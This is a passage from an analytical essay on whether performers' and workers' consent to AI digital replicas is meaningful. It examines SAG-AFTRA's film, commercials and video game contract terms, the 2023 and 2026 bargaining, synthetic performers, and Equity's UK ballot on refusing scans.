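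Indifference probably explains some of the compliance. Most students did not hesitate, and briefly handing a phone to a university researcher is not very dangerous. But indifference does not explain why students who complied felt less free than the others had expected. In the second experiment, 17 students who gave up their phones thought a reasonable person would have refused. They would have had little reason to think so if they hadn't minded the request.

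The non-compete survey supports the defender's case better. Among people who did not negotiate, 52 per cent said the terms were reasonable, 41 per cent assumed they were not negotiable, and only about 20 per cent feared creating tension or being fired. Some of the 52 per cent may have come to approve of a promise they could no longer take back, but it would be condescending to assume that all of them had. The 41 per cent were resigned to the clause, which is different from both fear and agreement.

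An applicant who signs out of resignation has still accepted an offer under Nozick's test. But if a worker never imagined refusing, it is harder for the employer to show valid consent under the European rules. An employer can reduce resignation fairly easily by stating, before anyone accepts the job, that the replica is optional. Fear is harder to remove because it depends on whether workers believe that statement.

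Workers' stated reasons for agreeing are limited evidence of whether they felt able to refuse, because people do not always know why they agreed. A better test would be to vary the conditions under which an employer asks and see whether workers' answers change.

### An experiment that would separate them

Suppose a company wants replicas of 200 trainers and lets researchers decide how it asks. Every trainer gets the same offer, with the twelve videos, fee and one-year term of clause B. For half of them, the manager sees each answer. For the other half, an outside organisation collects the answers, and the manager never learns who refused.

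If 90 out of 100 workers sign when their manager can see their choice, and 60 out of 100 sign when the manager cannot, then about a third of the 90 signers would have refused in private. If the figures were 90 and 88, fear of the manager would explain very little, and defenders of individual consent would have a strong case that most signers were willing or did not mind.

A manager would soon notice that some trainers had no replica and could infer that they had refused. To prevent this, the company could make replicas of only some of the people who agreed, chosen at random, so that a trainer without one might not have been picked. It would also be wise to assign whole offices to one method or the other, since colleagues talk. The researchers would have to ask the trainers whether they believed their answers were secret, just as Sommers and Bohns checked whether students believed they could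 refuse. If the trainers did not believe it, the researchers could conclude nothing from similar results in both groups.

A third group could separate the effect of fear from that of awkwardness. The manager would make the request in person, but the trainer would answer later on a confidential form. If more people refused in this group than when the manager waited for an answer, a company could get better consent by letting workers answer after the manager has left.

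Researchers have already run experiments with some of these features. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) divided 449 workers between one private and two public conditions to study how concern for their image affects their use of AI at work. When workers in the treatment group were asked whether the feedback on their work should include how much they had relied on AI, about 30 per cent asked to leave it out. Song and colleagues mention a field experiment on how career incentives affect what workers contribute to AI training, so some employers are evidently willing to take part in such research. They might be less willing to join a study that could show a regulator that their staff had agreed out of fear.

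Secret answers already exist in union ballots, but members there vote on a whole contract, not on whether a company may copy them individually.

Keeping answers secret in the experiment would protect workers from a resentful manager, but not from competition with each other. Ruth and Owen, the two presenters, would both still sign, because each earns more by signing regardless of what the other does. A high signing rate would therefore not show that workers like them were glad the company had asked.

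It would not work for clause A at hiring either, because an applicant cannot secretly refuse a condition of employment. Researchers could instead have a company mention the replica clause in some job advertisements and raise it with other applicants only after the offer, then count how many people withdraw or ask for changes. If the answers in the non-compete survey are a guide, people who learn of the clause late would object less often, even though fewer of them would think it reasonable.

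## What Hollywood's union contracts require

Film companies used to get permission to copy an actor through a line of fine print, or by sending the actor for a scan in the middle of a working day. SAG-AFTRA's union contracts now set when a company must ask, what it must tell the performer and what it must pay. State replica laws deal mainly with what the worker was told and who negotiated for them, so the contracts are a better test of how far rules can make consent meaningful when an employer asks.

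Of the three main contracts, the one for film and television has the most detailed terms. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) with the body that bargains for the major studios set out the original rules, and a four-year agreement amended them from 1 July 2026. The commercials contract has covered replicas since April 2025. Members ratified the video game contract in July 2025.

### Before the scan

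Under the film and television contract, a producer must notify a performer at least 48 hours before a session, usually a scan, to create an employment-based digital replica. If the producer hires the performer less than 48 hours before the session, the producer must give notice at the time of hiring.

The producer then needs the performer's consent to the session. The wording must be "clear and conspicuous", and the performer must sign or initial it separately from the rest of the employment contract, or sign a separate document. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, explains that putting the paragraph in bold type is not enough, because the performer must also be able to sign that paragraph on its own.

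A session to create a digital replica counts as work. If the performer is already working that day, the session is part of the working day. If not, the producer owes a full day's pay, or half a day's pay for a session of up to four hours that the producer scheduled around the performer's other commitments. The producer owes nothing extra if the performer's guaranteed fee already covers that day.

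These rules would have helped Ken Kho, the car technician who had three or four minutes to sign his arbitration agreement. Two days is long enough to call an agent or the union. But producers only have to give notice 48 hours before the scan, which can be after the performer has been hired. SAG-AFTRA told members that they could now decide whether they want a job that requires scanning, which is true if the producer mentions the scan during negotiations. Otherwise, a performer could accept a role in March, turn down other work for it, and first hear about the scan in May. In the survey of non-compete agreements, people who learned of the clause after accepting the job were about half as likely to negotiate as those who learned of it before.

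### Using the replica in the same production

Even after a performer agrees to be scanned, the producer needs separate consent to use the replica in any scene or soundtrack the performer did not record. This consent must include a reasonably specific description of the intended use in that film or programme. The producer has to ask again before going beyond that description.

Some members worried that the word "reasonably" would let producers give vague descriptions. SAG-AFTRA replied that it was confident an arbitrator would read the phrase as requiring a specific description, but it cited no ruling. It also told members that a producer who wants to use a replica throughout a television series must identify each episode and describe the replica's use in it. Writers often haven't finished the later episodes when producers hire the cast, so producers will usually have to wait and ask again.

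For a single film, the producer can obtain consent at hiring to both the scan and the use of the replica, as part of the employment contract, provided each consent is conspicuous and the use is described. The performer then signs while the job is still at stake.

No consent is necessary when the scene or soundtrack "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". This exception lets an editor move an actor's replica across a room without asking. Before the 2026 agreement, a producer could also write a new script after filming and argue that the altered scene matched it. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), "scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received on or before the last day they performed the scene.

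The 2026 agreement also makes clear that a replica made without a scan counts as employment-based and carries the same protections. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the performer's "physical participation", which suggests a scan, but a producer can now make a replica from the footage shot for the film itself. Such a replica arguably fell outside the 2023 definition. It didn't count as an independently created replica either, because that category excludes performers whom the production employs in the role.

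### What producers can do without asking

The exceptions to the consent rule are fairly broad. Besides scenes that stay substantially as scripted, producers need no consent for:

- ordinary post-production work, such as changes to make-up, wardrobe, timing, pitch, clarity or continuity
- changes to obtain a rating for a wider audience or to meet stricter broadcasting standards
- "an adjustment in dialogue or narration"
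- changes needed to sell the film in a particular market, such as replacing talk of a plane crash in the version shown on flights
- dubbing and the use of doubles where the union's older contracts already allow them
- digital depictions of acts that would seriously endanger a human performer, or of scenes in which the performer is unrecognisable, such as behind a mask

The item on dialogue is the loosest. The contract does not define the boundary between a correction nobody could object to, such as fixing a mispronounced name, and a new performance, such as a line that reverses what a character believes, even if it is only four words long. An arbitrator may have to decide. The studios and the union also recorded that producers have long used digital technology to alter performers and may continue "consistent with their historical practices". In a dispute, a producer would probably describe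 a new technique as an extension of an old one.

Of the exceptions, members questioned dubbing most directly in the union's published answers. Under the 2023 terms, a producer could make an actor appear to speak Spanish or Korean, with matching lip movements, without asking. The 2026 agreement requires consent before a producer uses a digital replica to dub a performance into another language, but only for productions that start principal photography, the main period of filming, on or after 1 July 2027.

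### Paying for the days the performer would have worked

If the replica appears in scenes that the performer would otherwise have acted in person, the producer must pay the performer for the days those scenes would have taken. The rate is the performer's own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. The producer estimates the number of days, but must do so in good faith using objective criteria.

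Suppose a film hires an actor for one day, a Monday, at $2,000. The producer gives notice, obtains her consent and scans her that afternoon, which adds nothing to her pay because the scan takes place during her working day. The producer then uses her replica in scenes that would have needed her on Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. She receives $2,000 for Monday and $6,000 for the three replaced days, a total of $8,000.

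If she had acted all the scenes herself, she would normally have earned $10,000, because film contracts usually pay an actor hired by the day for the idle days between working days. The replica rule leaves out those idle days, along with overtime and missed meal breaks. The producer therefore saves $2,000 on her wages, and probably more on studio time. She earns less but has four days free to take other work.

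The producer's estimate of how many days the replica replaced matters more than the idle day. If the producer counts two days instead of three, the performer loses $2,000. She may have no way of knowing how long a scene she never acted in would have taken to film. The union can take the dispute to arbitration, but it would have to show that the estimate was made in bad faith or without objective criteria, not merely that it was low.

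Performers also earn residuals, which are further payments when a film or programme is shown again or sold in a new market. If the replica's scenes stay in the finished film, the producer must generally pay the same kinds of residuals as if the performer had acted in them. Where residuals depend on time worked or salary, the calculation counts both the performer's own work and the replica's.

The producer owes nothing extra for the replica in three situations:

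- The performer's fee would have covered the work anyway. The contract's example is a guest actor with a major role in an hour-long programme, who works three days while the replica does the equivalent of three more.
- The replica appears in a scene that the performer acted in person. A producer who filmed an actor in the front seat of a car can use the replica to move them to the back seat for free.
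- The performer is a "Schedule F" performer, who has negotiated a flat fee above a set threshold. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) put the new threshold at $80,000 for a cinema film.

The first exception makes sense for the performer, because the guest actor loses no income and gains three free days. The production also benefits, because it can finish an episode with fewer days of filming. The flat-fee exception leaves the best-paid performers to protect themselves, which they can usually do because a studio that wants a particular star has to bargain with that star.

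For actors who work by the day, this pay rule removes most of what an employer would save by using a replica. Ruth and Owen, the two presenters, lost their income because of that saving. The rule doesn't help an actor who loses work to another actor's replica. If a producer gives a small part to the replica of someone already in the cast, the producer pays the person copied.

### Using the replica somewhere else

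A producer who owns a replica from one film cannot use it in another film, a game or an advertisement without the performer's consent and a separate negotiation over pay. The performer must sign a reasonably specific description of the new use, and the producer cannot get that signature when hiring the performer for the original film.

This rule would have done the most to help the invented trainer. A film producer cannot obtain an open-ended permission like clause A at hiring, no matter how prominent the wording or how generous the fee. By the time the producer asks for a second use, the performer already has the first job and can refuse without losing it.

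One exception covers projects that the producer has specifically identified as a group, such as a trilogy. A performer can consent at hiring to replicas in all three films if the producer describes the use in each. The consent for the later films is valid only if the producer employs the performer in them, or if the performer has died by the time production starts. So a studio cannot hire an actor for the first film and finish the trilogy with the replica alone while the actor is alive.

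SAG-AFTRA summarised the rule for members as consent at the time of use, but the contract requires only that consent come before the use and not at hiring. On a literal reading, a producer could ask in the third week of filming, when the actor has two weeks of work left and would like a part in the next film. That is close to the manager's position in clause B, although the actor has a contract for the remaining work and the trainer had none.

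The minimum pay for a new use is the union's daily rate plus any residuals, unless another SAG-AFTRA contract covers that medium and sets its own minimum. The contract requires no additional pay for using a flat-fee performer's replica, but the performer still has to consent and can make more pay a condition of consenting.

Separate rules cover independently created replicas, such as one that an actor owns and licenses to a studio for a film they don't otherwise work on. The union's 2023 contract required signed consent with a specific description of the intended use, plus contributions to the union's pension and health plans, but it left actors to negotiate their own fees. The 2026 agreement makes the daily rate the minimum fee and adds residuals, which prevents anyone from undercutting established actors by licensing a replica for a fee as low as $50.

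Producers do not need consent for an independently created replica if the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, would cover its use, as in satire, criticism or a film about real events. A biographical film may therefore include a replica of a performer who did not agree to it.

For both kinds of replica, a performer's consent continues after death unless the performer explicitly limited it. If the performer never consented, the producer must ask whoever holds the rights, or the union if the producer cannot find the rights holder. SAG-AFTRA told members that it would first make sure the producer had tried every reasonable way to find that person.

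### Background actors

Background actors, or extras, play the people in the streets and restaurants behind the main cast. They have much less bargaining power than named performers, and their contract terms are less favorable.

The consent process for extras is nearly the same. A producer must give 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at booking if that is later, describe the intended use, and get a separately signed consent. Extras often sign on a voucher, the form that records a day's work and pay. An extra scanned on a day when they are not otherwise working earns one day's pay, which has been at least $231 for eight hours since July 2026 (Hochfeld, 2026, *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract*).

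The contract does not require a producer to pay an extra for each day that the replica appears in the background of the same film. If a crowd scene takes six days to film, an extra who works all six earns at least $1,386. An extra who works only on the first day, when the producer scans them, earns $231 and receives no daily payment for the other five days if the replica appears in the crowd.

Members noticed this gap, and SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* answers them by citing two limits on producers. A producer may not use an extra's replica "to circumvent the engagement" of that extra, so a producer who would have hired someone for a week cannot scan them on Monday and send them home. Replicas also may not replace the human extras the contract requires for a scene. That number is now up to 26 for television programmes and up to 85 for cinema films.

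The required number of extras is easier to enforce than the ban on circumvention, because anyone can count the people on set. Proving circumvention means proving how many days the producer would have hired the extra without the replica, and the producer controls most of the evidence. Above the required number, the ban on circumvention is the only protection. A television scene with 200 diners could have 26 paid people and 174 figures generated from scans of extras, as long as the producer would not otherwise have hired those particular extras for that work.

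SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) also argues that if producers have to hire human extras anyway, they have little reason to pay for expensive replicas to do the same work. That was a fair point in 2024, but it depends on replicas being expensive, and a company can now make a passable avatar from one photograph in minutes.

An extra whose replica plays a principal part earns the minimum rate for a named performer, for as many days as the part would have taken. If a producer alters an extra's lips so that they appear to speak a line, the extra also earns that rate. To use the replica in another production, the producer needs new consent and must pay at least the background rate for the day. This rule is stricter than the one for the main cast, which makes an exception for trilogies. The replica rules do not apply to "tiling", the older technique of filming one group in several places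 and combining the shots into a larger crowd.

Many extras had already signed vouchers that let producers use their "simulated likeness and voice". SAG-AFTRA's first answers to members took the position that such language was void, but admitted that the union had no arbitration decisions to support this. By July 2024 it told extras plainly that the wording has no effect where it conflicts with the union contract, and that a producer has no valid consent unless it followed the contract's procedure. The *J.I. Case* decision supports the union because it held that an individual agreement cannot waive what a collective agreement guarantees.

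### Storage, sale and strikes

In 2024 the contract had no rules on how producers must store replicas. SAG-AFTRA told members to rely on state law and said it would raise the subject again. Since July 2026, producers must limit access to people with a legitimate business need and take commercially reasonable steps against unauthorised copying. They also may not use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for anything unrelated to the production, except to run security devices such as door scanners. This restriction doesn't cover the face scans and voice recordings used to make replicas, so performers have to rely on the consent rules to control those.

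A studio may also sell its library or go bankrupt. The union's earlier view was that the duty to obtain consent would follow the replica to its new owner, though it conceded that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. Under the 2026 agreement, the original producer remains responsible after a transfer unless the new owner promises in writing to follow the replica rules, including arbitration, and the union approves the new owner's ability to pay. Ability to pay matters because a performer can do little with a promise from a company that has no money. The union has 21 days to respond and may not unreasonably refuse.

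The rules on strikes have changed more. A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping work, and a replica can do some of that work. In 2023 and 2024 SAG-AFTRA advised that producers would need consent for new uses of a replica during a strike, and that members could refuse it. But if a performer had consented before the strike, SAG-AFTRA accepted that the producer could keep using the replica within the limits of that consent. A studio that had obtained specific consents before a strike could therefore have kept filming scenes with replicas of striking performers.

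Under the 2026 agreement, a producer may not use a performer's or extra's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the person could refuse to work. Consent signed before the strike no longer permits such use. Producers can still make changes that never needed consent, such as finishing scenes that remain substantially as scripted. If another union is on strike and the actors' contract obliges them to keep working, producers can presumably keep using their replicas.

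The strike rule protects performers from pressure they could not resist individually. Without it, an actor who refused to let a producer use their replica during a strike would lose a fee while the film went ahead with someone else's replica. Because the contract forbids this use regardless of what any member has signed, a producer gains nothing by persuading members one at a time.

### Refusing to be scanned

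The March 2024 bulletin opens with a member asking whether a producer can refuse to hire a performer who does not agree to a digital replica. "The short answer is yes," SAG-AFTRA replies. It explains that producers have always been able to refuse to hire anyone for any lawful reason, and that they made scanning a condition of employment before the contract too, though less openly. Under the contract, members gained advance notice of the requirement.

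The 2026 agreement does not appear to have changed this. The Association of Talent Agents' list of new replica terms contains no rule against rejecting a performer who declines a scan, though the list is an excerpt from a summary of the tentative deal. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an account of the 2026 terms by a law firm for employers, does not mention such a rule either, and employers' lawyers would be quick to warn about a new limit on whom producers may hire. The union would also have had good reason to publicize the rule, but in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, described the AI terms as many small and medium-sized pieces that add up to a fundamental improvement.

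The new agreement requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" when they ask to scan someone. This should discourage a studio from scanning its entire cast in case the files are useful one day. But the requirement is easy to meet, because a producer could say that the ending may need to be reshot after an actor has left for another job, which would be true of nearly every film.

Producers also do not have to disclose their reason automatically when they hire someone. The word "automatically" suggests that a performer who asks might be entitled to an answer, or that the union could demand one in a dispute. But an applicant competing for a part is unlikely to ask the producer to justify the scan. If performers never hear the reason, it cannot help them decide whether to consent, so the rule works mainly as a check that the union can apply afterwards.

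The 2023 replica terms don't settle what happens to a performer who already has the part and then declines the scan. That performer is in a stronger position than an applicant, because the producer has signed a contract with them and may owe them their guaranteed pay. Their consent would mean very little if the producer could dismiss them without pay for refusing, and the union would have a strong argument against a producer who tried. But they may still feel pressure to agree if they want to work for that producer again.

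The change on replicas made without scans also weakens an actor's ability to refuse. A producer who can build a replica from the film's own footage does not need to scan the actor, so declining a scan no longer prevents the replica. The actor can then only refuse consent to its use, and for uses in the same film, the producer can make that consent a condition of the job as well.

When a performer is being hired, a job that requires scanning is still an offer in Nozick's sense. The performer gets better information and better pay than the trainer did but has no protected right to refuse, so their consent would probably fail the European regulators' test.

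SAG-AFTRA argues partly that the alternative was worse, because performers faced the same condition without warning. It can also point out that casting is always a choice among applicants. A director can reject an actor for being too tall, and it would be hard to prove that the real reason was refusing the scan. But race and sex discrimination can be just as hard to prove, and the law still prohibits them in hiring.

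### Commercials and video games

The 2025 commercials contract was the first to include detailed provisions on replicas, according to Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*. These provisions let producers generate new performances without the performer present, according to *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025). The producer must give 48 hours' notice before services to create or use a replica, or shorter notice if it hires the performer later than that (DLA Piper, 2025). The film contract's 48-hour requirement applies only to creating a replica. An actor in a commercial therefore has a fixed period to think about the replica's use, which is what viewers will see.

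The video game contract, which runs until 31 October 2028, addresses two problems that films do not have. The first is that a performer can't see everything a replica did, as they could by watching a film, because a game may contain thousands of lines that most players never trigger. Within 90 days of the game's release, the company must send the performer a report of how it used the replica, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The film terms require no such report, though an actor whose replica has replaced three days of work could use one to check the producer's estimate.

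The other problem is speech generated during play. The AI version of Darth Vader in *Fortnite* answered players in real time, so no one could have shown the performer's family a script. A description of such a use can cover the character, the game and the subjects the character may discuss, but not the exact lines.

The games contract mostly bars companies from getting consent for future games when they hire a performer, much as film producers cannot get it for unrelated films. Game performers can also suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike. But the contract limits their ability to withdraw consent once a replica is generating speech in real time. Companies have an obvious reason to want this limit, since removing a voice could break a character in a game that players have already bought.

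This restricts performers' ability to withdraw where it would be most useful. Actors can object to a scripted line before anyone records it, but when a replica improvises, they can discover only afterwards that it says things they would never have agreed to. By then the contract has limited their right to withdraw, so they may learn about the problem from the usage report without having a way to stop it.

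### Information, pressure and price

A worker may sign without knowing what they are agreeing to, without being able to refuse comfortably, or for too little in return. The film and television rules address these three problems unevenly.

| What the rule addresses | Rules in the film and television contract |
|---|---|
| Information | Notice of a scan; separately signed consent; a specific description of each use; a fixed meaning for "scripted" |
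| Pressure | No consent at hiring for unrelated productions; no use of replicas in strikes where performers could refuse to work; a business reason for scanning |
| Price | Pay for replaced days; residuals; minimum pay in other productions and for independently created replicas; required numbers of human extras |

The contracts' rules on information are their most complete. They go further than the state laws because the producer must describe how a replica will be used even if the performer has a lawyer or an agent.

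Some pay rules also reduce the pressure on performers to consent. A producer who must pay an actor $6,000 for three days of a replica's work has less reason to insist on the replica than one who could use it for free. But producers pay no additional wage to use an extra's replica beyond the required number of extras, or a guest actor's replica within the guaranteed fee, so they are most likely to present scanning as a condition of the job to these performers. The guest actor loses little by agreeing, but the extra may lose days of work.

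The ban on obtaining consent for other productions at hiring is the most useful of the rules on pressure, because producers cannot ask and performers therefore do not need the courage to refuse. The same approach would work for the original film if the contract made producers wait until after hiring to ask, and guaranteed the job to anyone who declined. Studios would object that some scenes cannot be made without a replica. That is true for a few roles, and an actor who plays both a character and that character's younger self may have to accept a replica to take the part, but the argument is much harder to make for crowd scenes.

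All of these rules also share a weakness in enforcement, because claims under the replica section go to arbitration, where "remedies shall be limited to monetary damages". An arbitrator who finds that a producer used a replica without consent can order the producer to pay but not to cut the scene. A studio with a large enough budget could therefore use a replica without consent and treat the damages as an added cost. A performer who would have refused at any price might still have a claim under state law to stop the film, but could not rely on the contract to bring it.

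## What bargaining over replicas has produced so far

SAG-AFTRA won these terms over three years of bargaining that included two long strikes. The terms help a performer refuse a replica only if the producer has no easy substitute for that performer. The negotiations over invented actors therefore matter as much as those over copies of real ones.

### The scanning dispute of 2023

In July 2023, talks broke down between SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming companies. Next TV reported that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the studios wanted to scan background actors and control their likenesses forever in return for one day's pay. The Authors Guild says the demand was for a scan that the studios could use for any purpose, including training AI, in return for half a day's pay.

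The studios denied this on 13 July in the AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023). They said their "current" proposal let a company use an extra's replica only in the film the extra was hired for. Any other use would need the extra's consent and separate bargaining, with a minimum payment. The word "current" leaves open whether an earlier draft allowed wider use, so both sides may have been describing real proposals.

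The rules on extras in the contract that ended the strike are close to what the studios said they were offering. If the studios' account is right, the strike changed less about scanning than the publicity suggested. But the studios may have changed their position only because a strike was near. According to *AMPTP Says It Agreed to SAG-AFTRA Demand for 'Informed Consent' on AI*, an unofficial copy of a Variety report, the studios said they had told the union verbally on 12 July, two days before the strike began, that they accepted informed consent.

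In the same report, Crabtree-Ireland described a performer who must grant permanent rights to a replica or lose the job, and called the result "fictional consent". Under the final contract, performers can refuse replica use in future projects without losing the job on offer, but they can still lose it by refusing a replica for that job.

The SAG-AFTRA strike lasted 118 days, from 14 July to 9 November 2023, and replicas were only one of the issues. The union's *An Important TV/Theatrical/Streaming Strike Update* gives its opening demand as an 11 per cent pay rise in the first year, against a studio limit of 5 per cent. The two sides settled on 7 per cent. SAG-AFTRA announced that members then ratified the contract by 78.33 per cent to 21.67, on a turnout of 38.15 per cent.

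### The contracts that followed

The union reached its next large deal, with advertisers, without a strike. Members approved the commercials contracts in May 2025 by 96.90 per cent to 3.10, and SAG-AFTRA valued the gains at $218.4 million over three years.

Video game negotiations took much longer. Performers stopped work for the major game companies on 26 July 2024, after well over a year of talks in which AI was the main obstacle. A bargaining document SAG-AFTRA (2025) published in March shows one reason the strike went on. The union wanted its rules to cover every replica, regardless of when or where the company had obtained the underlying performance. By the union's account, the companies wanted to cover only work done after the agreement was signed, leaving out earlier games and anything publicly available, such as YouTube videos. Performers cannot withhold recordings a company already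 has, so for anyone with a long career the companies' proposal would have protected only a small part of their recorded work. The document predates the final deal, so it does not show which side gave way.

The union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025, and 95.04 per cent of voters approved the contract the following month, according to The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA Members Vote In Favor Of Deal, Video Game Voice Actor*. Pay rose immediately by 15.17 per cent, equal to the three yearly rises in the 2023 film contract compounded, so game performers had in effect caught up.

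The 2026 film and television talks were calm by comparison. They began on 9 February, paused in mid-March while the studios negotiated with the writers, and ended in a tentative deal on 2 May, almost two months before the old contract expired. Dalton (2026) writes in the Associated Press report *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that a walkout never seemed likely.

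| Contract | Strike | Votes in favour | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and television, 2023 | 118 days | 78.33% | 38.15% |
| Commercials, 2025 | None | 96.90% | Not found |
| Video games, 2025 | Almost 11 months | 95.04% | Not found |
| Film and television, 2026 | None | 91.42% | 19.25% |

*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026) reports that members also ratified four-year contracts for television animation in October 2026. That deal expanded the AI protections too.

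These votes are weak evidence of what members think of the replica terms, because each ballot covered a whole contract, and the 2026 one included a long-awaited merger of two pension plans. The studios proposed that the 2026 contract run four years instead of the usual three, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the union accepted only after the employers made the extra year worthwhile. Yearly rises fell to 3 per cent. The union may have given up some pay for stronger AI rules, or it may have accepted the usual rate because there was no strike to settle.

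Low turnout weakens the evidence further. About 30 per cent of eligible members voted on the 2023 contract and about 18 per cent on the 2026 one. The share of eligible members voting against also fell, from roughly 8 per cent to under 2 per cent, so there is no sign of growing opposition. Actors who had never faced a scan had little reason to study the replica clauses, though the clauses bind them as much as anyone.

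### When a producer can invent an actor

Suppose an actor refuses a replica and the producer instead generates a face that belongs to nobody. The actor still has the right to refuse, but the refusal has done the producer almost no harm, because the producer can use a synthetic performer without getting its consent, paying it residuals or worrying that it will strike.

The 2023 contract required producers to notify the union and bargain if they wanted to use a synthetic performer. By 2026 the issue had become associated with Tilly Norwood, a much-publicised AI-generated actress. Before the talks, people expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly Tax", a payment into a compensation fund equal to what a union member would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a non-starter because studios were not yet using synthetic performers and prefer not to write rules for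 technology without an established use. TheWrap implies that the commercials contract already contains some version of the payment.

According to the Association of Talent Agents, the studios instead agreed that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must give notice and bargain on a strict schedule. If they break these commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what a human performer would have earned.

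An example with invented numbers shows how a fee differs from a test. Suppose a small part would cost $6,000 in wages and a synthetic performer costs $500 to generate. The fee would add $6,000, bringing the cost of the synthetic to $6,500, so the producer would save nothing. Under the test, a producer who breaks the rule pays the $500, plus damages set by an arbitrator if the union brings a case and wins. If the damages equalled the wage, the producer would still save money on average unless the union won more than nine cases in ten. If they were double the wage, the union would need to win only a little under half. The open-ended damages are therefore the most valuable part of the clause, and nobody yet knows how large they will be.

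Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty will itself deter producers. He expects negotiation and possible arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around bookings for studios, crew and cast. This is a reasonable point about a film that is already shooting, but a producer who plans a synthetic character a year ahead could easily allow for the extra month.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". If saving money counted, the test would permit what the union wanted to prevent. An arbitrator might well exclude savings, because the clause refers to value to the motion picture, but a producer could argue that money saved on one role pays for better effects elsewhere. "Do not intend" is also an odd phrase to enforce, because a producer could say that its intentions had changed. However, the clause on damages would mean very little if that were a complete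 defence.

The test also requires a producer to show that the synthetic adds value compared with a digital replica as well as with a human actor. Crabtree-Ireland argues that this greatly narrows the exception because the two technologies have nearly the same capabilities. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union will ask why a replica of a member couldn't perform it. That member would have to consent and be paid.

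This protects performers as a group better than it protects an individual who refuses a replica. According to the summary, digital replication "may be considered human performance" for the purpose of the test, so a producer can meet its commitment to human performance by using a replica of a human performer. If one actor declines a replica, the producer can give the part to another who accepts, without having to justify the choice, much as Owen lost his videos to Ruth's replica.

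The definition also leaves out an invented face with a hired actor's voice, because a synthetic performer must be unrecognisable as any real person and "not voiced by a natural person". Perkins Coie, a law firm, explains that the 2023 contract treated such a character as a digital replica. The producer would then need the voice actor's consent, but whoever might have played the part on screen would have no say.

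The union also did not win performers the right to refuse to have their work used to train AI. If an unaffiliated company pays a producer to license performances for training a commercial AI system open to the public, the producer must now tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause does not cover studios that train their own systems. A performer who refuses every replica could therefore still have their work used to train software that generates a replacement.

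### Whether anyone has enforced the rules

The best-known legal complaint is the labour charge that SAG-AFTRA filed on 19 May 2025 over Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite*. The union filed it against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games.

There appears to be no public ruling on the charge. Many such charges are settled or withdrawn, and the video game contract, which came less than two months later, may have removed much of the reason to pursue this one. The charge does not seem to have deterred Epic. In April 2026 it announced a tool that lets *Fortnite* creators add AI characters that talk with players, according to Carcasole, in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*. The tool need not copy anyone's voice, so it may raise the problem of synthetic performers more than the problem of replicas.

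No grievance or arbitration award over a replica seems to have become public, though the film contract has been in force for three years. Producers may be following the rules or using few replicas. The union may be settling complaints privately, since arbitration is not a public court. Performers may also not notice breaches, especially extras, who would have to recognise themselves in a crowd. The lack of public cases therefore doesn't show whether producers are complying.

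No public decision has therefore interpreted the central phrases in these contracts. An actor's agent who wants to know whether a description is "reasonably specific", or whether a change of dialogue needs consent, has the opinions of the union and the studios but no decision to cite. Arbitration awards would help even if the union lost some cases, because performers would at least learn what the terms they had signed mean.

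The studios and the union don't seem to publish how many replicas producers have made, how many performers declined, or what happened to those who did. Some of this information must exist, because game companies have to send performers reports on the use of their replicas, and film producers keep signed consents. Without the totals, outsiders can describe the rules but not how often they change what happens on a set.

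### Britain's vote on refusing scans

In December 2025 the British performers' union, Equity, asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set in order to secure AI protections, a question that was not on the American ballots. Equity balloted 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked since 2021 under its agreements with Pact, the trade body for film and television producers, according to IBC. Turnout was 75.1 per cent, and 99.6 per cent of those who voted said they would refuse.

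That is about 5,800 people who said they would refuse together. The vote was only indicative, and Equity would have needed a formal statutory ballot before calling for industrial action. Refusing a producer is also harder than saying in a survey that you would, as the students who imagined handing over their phones showed. Still, a producer can replace a single actor who declines a scan with the next one on the list, but would run out of actors if thousands refused.

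Pact had argued that such protections were hard to agree on because the future of AI was so uncertain, Screen Daily reported. American studios made nearly the same argument against a fee for synthetic performers. The argument has some merit, since a badly written rule could last for years. But if unions wait until a technology is in common use, producers will have built their budgets around it and will be harder to persuade.

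Pact made a better offer within about a month of the ballot. BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) reports that Equity kept negotiating and warned that it would hold a statutory ballot if the offer fell short. The timing suggests that the ballot helped, though the talks were already under way.

The American deal then gave Equity a minimum to aim for. After SAG-AFTRA members ratified it in June 2026, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Equity had sent a delegation to Los Angeles in April, during the American talks, according to The Canary (2026).

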